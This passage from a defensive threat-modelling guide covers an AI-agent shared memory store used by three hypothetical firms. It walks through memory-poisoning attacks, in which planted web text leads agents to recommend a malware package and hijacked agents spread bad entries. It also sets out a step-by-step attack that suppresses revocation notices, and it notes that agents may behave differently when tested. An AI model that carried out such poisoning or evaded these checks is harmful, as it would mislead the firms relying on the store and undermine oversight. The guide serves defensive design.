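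| Attacker and attack | Review before storage | Provenance labels | Confirmation before sensitive actions | Endorsement quorum | Least privilege | Short-lived credentials | Key change | Signed entries | Public log | Encryption | Hardware isolation | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: plants text that misleads agents | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | – | – | – | – | Limits |
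| Hijacked agent: publishes bad entries | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | Limits | – | – | – | Limits |
| Dishonest member: publishes a lie | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | – | Limits |
| Dishonest member: copies too much | – | Limits | – | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | – | – | – |
| Revoked member: reads new entries | – | Limits | – | – | Limits | Limits | Stops | – | – | – | – | – |
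| Revoked member: old entries mislead agents | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | Limits | – | – | – | Limits |
| Store operator: reads entries | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Stops | Limits | – |
| Store operator: alters entries | – | – | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Store operator: hides or rolls back entries | – | – | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
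| Supplier: ships a malicious plugin | – | – | – | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | – | – | Limits |

Only three of the table's 120 cells are rated "stops", and the defences in all three rely on cryptography. No defence in the table stops a plausible lie, so a team has to combine several partial ones. If three independent checks each miss 30% of bad entries, together they miss only 2.7%, but checks that run the same model are rarely independent.

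Some of the cells may look wrong at first:

- Signed entries do nothing about an outsider because an honest member's agent signs the planted text. With a hijacked agent or a dishonest member, the signatures at least help the team find the writer's other entries.
- Short-lived credentials do nothing about a hijacked agent, which keeps renewing them in its owner's name. They limit the dishonest member only because that class includes thieves with stolen keys.
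- Confirmation doesn't stop a member from copying too much, since the member is the person who confirms. A malicious plugin may be able to change what the user sees before confirming.
- Encryption alone does nothing about a revoked member, who already has the key. It does limit an operator that wants to hide a correction, because the operator can't read the entries to find it.
- A quorum does nothing about an operator that counts the votes. It would help if readers checked signed endorsements themselves.
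- A clean copy can make things worse after a revocation by restoring the former member's access.

Provenance labels could earn a "stops" only with blocking rules so strict that agents could hardly use a shared store.

Confirmation is rated only "limits" partly because people tire of being asked. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on identity for AI agents, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask for approval too often.

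The supplier row has few defences because the best ones, pinning and reproducible builds, protect software rather than entries. A team should add columns for defences like these wherever a row has few defences.

### Three firms and a rented store

Suppose three small software companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have 20 agents each. The 60 agents share fixes for software problems in a store that the firms rent from a cloud company. Cedar is about to leave on good terms. Alder and Birch write a threat model, beginning with what they want to protect, in order of importance:

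1. The integrity of the fixes, because agents write and run code based on them.
2. Freshness, especially for corrections to insecure fixes.
3. The confidentiality of server addresses and unpatched flaws, which can appear in entries and in queries.
4. Attribution, because a firm that causes damage may have to pay for it.
5. Availability, which matters least because the agents can work without the store for a day.

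Their assumptions are:

- The developers' laptops and the encryption software are sound.
- Each firm's administrator is honest. The administrators exchanged keys in person, and each one signs the keys of their own firm's agents.
- The model provider sees decrypted entries but doesn't misuse them.
- The cloud company may read, alter or hide anything, but it doesn't cooperate with a member.

The rest of the document covers the six classes:

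| Class | Chosen defences | Accepted risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Try each fix in a sandbox against hidden tests; install only approved packages; have a person approve changes to live systems | A bad fix may pass the tests | Put 20 harmless false facts on a test website and count how many agents use |
| Hijacked agent | Keep new memories private by default; don't load shared entries at startup | Bad entries remain until someone notices | Tell a test agent to add a harmless phrase to everything it writes, and count the agents that repeat it within a week |
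| Dishonest member | Require endorsements from a developer at the writer's firm and one at another firm | Any member can copy the whole store | Mix 20 wrong fixes with real ones and count how many the developers endorse |
| Revoked member (Cedar) | Stop renewing tokens; change the group's key; change any passwords found in entries; give Cedar's entries a new owner | Cedar keeps its copies | With Cedar's agreement, try one of its agents' old credentials on every server |
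| Store operator | Encrypt, sign and search on the firms' own machines; compare log heads daily; keep a weekly copy elsewhere | The cloud company sees when agents use the store and can hide an entry for up to a day | Show Birch yesterday's version of a test store and time the alarm |
| Supplier | Pin the plugin by its hash; have a person review updates | The model provider can copy what it reads | Offer the firms' machines an altered plugin and check that they refuse it |

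The second row of this table depends on the third, since endorsements also make it harder for a hijacked agent to spread bad entries. Other defences conflict, because firms that search locally can't limit how much any member reads. Giving up that limit seems reasonable for a collection of software fixes, but it would be a poor trade for customer records.

The firms also rejected a quorum of ten agents, because a single firm could reach it alone. Instead, they count developers at different firms. If two developers each spot 60% of bad fixes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16% of bad fixes (0.4 × 0.4). That is still a lot, so the firms also run the fixes in a sandbox.

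Cedar's planned departure makes revocation easier. Suppose each agent has one token that lasts for 50 operations or ten minutes, whichever comes first. If Alder and Birch cut Cedar off without warning, its 20 agents could perform up to 1,000 more operations. If the firms stop renewing Cedar's tokens ten minutes before it leaves, they will all have expired by the time it does.

### A revocation notice that never arrives

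So far we have assumed that the cloud company doesn't cooperate with a member. That assumption fails if someone at Cedar wants to keep using the store and a technician at the cloud company is willing to help.

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a permission system that shows exactly what such a pair could gain. The system is meant for places without a reliable network, so a machine has to decide whom to trust using only the signed statements it already has. These statements are of four types: an attestation states a fact, a vouch passes on permissions, a revocation withdraws one earlier statement, and a burn permanently ends the signer's own identity.

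Each machine has a list of the identities it trusts and the most permissions each may grant. When an agent asks for access, the machine discards withdrawn statements and looks for a chain of vouches from a trusted identity to the agent. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in every link. Suppose Birch's machines trust Alder's administrator to grant permission to read, publish and endorse. The administrator lets Cedar read and publish, and Cedar lets one of its agents read. That agent can read but not publish.

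The attack goes as follows:

1. At noon, Alder's administrator signs a revocation of Cedar's vouch and uploads it to the store.
2. The technician delivers it to Alder's machines but not to Birch's.
3. Cedar's agent shows Birch's machines its old chain of vouches. Every signature is valid and they have no revocation, so they accept it.

Kuri acknowledges that someone who suppresses or delays revocations can keep old permissions in effect. But hiding a statement can't create a new permission, which limits the damage. An agent that could only read at noon still can't publish at one o'clock. Least privilege therefore has to be in place before a member leaves.

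Giving permissions an expiry time also helps, because the technician can hide a revocation but can't forge a renewal. The old permissions run out even if Birch never hears from Alder. Vouchsafe deliberately doesn't model time, so an application that needs expiry has to add it and find a clock it can trust.

Kuri's rules also affect who can remove a departing firm's access, and how. Only the signer of a vouch can revoke it, so Birch can't withdraw what Alder granted. A single valid chain is enough for access, so if Birch had also vouched for Cedar, Cedar would keep its access until both Alder and Birch revoked their vouches. If the machines trust Cedar's identity directly, there is no vouch to revoke, and an administrator has to remove Cedar from the list on each machine.

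Cedar could also do damage while leaving. If the store saved fixes as attestations, Cedar could burn its identity, and machines would discard every fix it had signed.

The technician can use the same trick against the key change. If Birch's agents don't receive the notice, they keep encrypting new entries with the old key, and the technician can pass those entries to Cedar. The firms could tell agents to publish only if they have a member list that an administrator signed within the past hour. If Birch's 20 agents each publish two entries an hour, this would limit the exposure to about 40 entries at most. It would also stop all publishing within an hour whenever the lists failed to arrive.

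### False endorsements for an outsider's text

An outsider can also benefit from a dishonest member. Suppose the firms had chosen the quorum of ten agents. An outsider publishes a web page that recommends a package containing malware as a fix for a common build error. One of Birch's agents reads the page and proposes the fix in good faith. A dishonest developer at Cedar, which has not left yet, then uses several agents to endorse it.

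This would be harder for either attacker alone. The outsider would have to fool ten honest reviewers, and the developer would have to publish the lie under their own name. Together, they get an entry with an innocent author, and the developer looks like one of several people who made the same mistake.

If honest reviewers each spot the problem 60% of the time, the chance that the entry reaches the quorum without an objection depends on how many of the ten endorsements the developer controls:

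| Endorsements the developer controls | Chance of reaching the quorum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 10 | 100% |

Requiring the two endorsements to come from different firms prevents the last case, because Cedar's accounts can then supply only one of them. But the other reviewer has to catch the problem alone, so the chance of failure rises from 16% to 40%. The list of approved packages is the better defence here, as long as the dishonest developer can't add to it.

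### Which cells change

| Who cooperates | Attack | Defence | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked member and operator | Reading new entries | Key change | Stops | Limits |
| Revoked member and operator | Reading new entries | Short-lived credentials | Limits | – |
| Any member and operator | Operator reads entries | Encryption | Stops | – |
| Identity service and operator | Operator alters entries | Signed entries | Stops | – |
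| Outsider and member with Sybil identities | Planting text | Endorsement quorum | Limits | – |
| Outsider and dishonest reviewer | Planting text | Review before storage | Limits | – |

Short-lived credentials fail in the second row because the operator can ignore the expiry time and hand over the encrypted entries. Encryption fails if even one member gives the operator the group's key. Signatures fail if the identity service gives readers a false key, though this wouldn't work against the three firms, whose administrators exchanged their keys in person.

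Each of the three "stops" can be defeated by a pair of attackers. Six classes make 15 pairs, plus larger groups, so a team can save time by taking each "stops" in turn, writing down what it depends on and asking who could break that. For instance, a key change depends on everyone receiving the notice, which the operator could prevent.

### What to do first

The firms can't do everything at once. A simple way to set priorities is to multiply the yearly chance of an attack by the damage it would do and the share of that damage a defence would prevent. Dividing the result by the defence's cost shows what the firms gain for each day of work. These figures are invented:

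| Work | Yearly chance | Damage, in working days | Share prevented | Days saved | Cost in days | Days saved per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the plugin | 10% | 200 | 70% | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Remove Cedar's tokens and change the key | 30% | 60 | 90% | 16.2 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Test fixes in a sandbox | 50% | 80 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Compare log heads | 2% | 300 | 80% | 4.8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Move the search to confidential hardware | 2% | 300 | 30% | 1.8 | 30 | 0.06 |

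Sandbox tests save the most days in total but rank third because they take longer to set up. They are still worth doing, as is everything else above the last row.

The chances are guesses, so the firms should check whether different guesses would change the ranking of the defences. If an attack by the operator were three times as likely, comparing log heads would save 4.8 days per day of work and move up to second place. Confidential hardware would stay last even if the attack were ten times as likely.

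Defences can also overlap. Once the firms compare log heads, confidential hardware prevents less additional damage, so they should recalculate the benefit of the remaining defences after each piece of work. They should also include the time and resources each defence takes to run. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) compares defences by the delay they add, the extra tokens they use and the computing power they need. The firms should count reviewers' time as well.

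Averages can hide a loss that would ruin a firm. A leak of a customer's unpatched flaws can't be undone, whereas developers can usually reverse a bad code change. The firms should rank defences against irreversible damage higher than the averages alone would suggest.

### How this compares with official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. They recommend many of the same defences, including least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is done, human approval for high-impact actions, and a list of approved tools and versions. They also suggest classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

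They recommend keeping a registry of all authorised agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and rejecting any key that isn't in it. This would improve the firms' plan because it could reveal a forgotten Cedar agent that the firms' test of a single agent might miss.

Two of the agencies' other recommendations need more caution in a shared store. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little protection if the agents share a model or read the same bad entry, as Shen and colleagues' reviewing agent did. They also recommend being able to return a system to a known good state, but a store that does this must reapply every revocation made after that state was saved.

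The guidance doesn't cover a store operator that hides entries or shows different members different versions of the store, or what a departed member's entries may still do. The agencies do warn that analysing components separately isn't enough, and they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions across a whole system, including the people in it.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while the three firms let agents prepare changes to live software. Human approval reduces the risk of these changes, but not enough to make the task low-risk.

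The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published its own summary of the joint guidance. The summary tells organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent system, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The three firms' plan doesn't specify who can stop an agent system. If one of Birch's agents starts publishing malware at night, Alder needs to know whether it may block that agent without asking. In August, the NCSC also urged organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls, according to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

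In the US, NIST is still developing much of its advice. Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

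Fisher and Galluzzo point to a protocol called DPoP as a useful addition to short-lived credentials. It requires a token's sender to prove it has a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The firms could adopt DPoP now.

The project behind these posts may not cover much of the firms' problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the project's concept paper excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Agents use a shared store in a very similar way. Managing external agents from untrusted sources is also outside the project's scope, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, though later versions might include it. That would leave out a store open to strangers, and perhaps Cedar's agents once Alder and Birch stop trusting them.

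NIST also plans sets of security controls for different kinds of AI. Under a US executive order, it now calls AI "super intelligence". In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the set for multi-agent systems as a proposal, and the only draft available was an outline for predictive AI.

### Can a table like this be trusted?

A completed table can make a team feel safer than it is. The entry "Limits" could describe a filter that catches most attacks or one that catches hardly any, and Torres and colleagues' detector did both, depending on how the attacks were worded. The table also leaves out any attack that nobody thought of. Attackers can read the same research as the team and look for the weakest defence.

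Testing works well for the three "stops" cells, because one successful attack proves the cell wrong. If Cedar's old key opens a new entry, the key change has failed. Tests of the operator are similarly clear, because Birch's machines either detect that the store is yesterday's or they don't.

Testing is less convincing for the cells marked "limits". Even if 14% of planted facts worked on average, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the firms' 20 misled an agent. To rule out a success rate of 5% or more with the same confidence, the firms would need 59 attempts without a success. The attempts would also have to be independent and resemble what a real attacker would write.

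The six agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current agent security tests, that these tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. They consider reliable validation nearly impossible where such gaps remain.

On balance, the table is worth having if the firms treat it as a list of things to try to break. They should replace each "limits" with the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date, and mark the other cells as untested until someone tries them. It would also help to ask an outsider who hasn't seen the table to attack a test store, since an outsider may find a missing row. Some results will go out of date. A new model could change how agents react to planted text. After Cedar leaves, Alder and Birch will have to endorse every fix between them, so they should repeat the test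 with the 20 wrong fixes.
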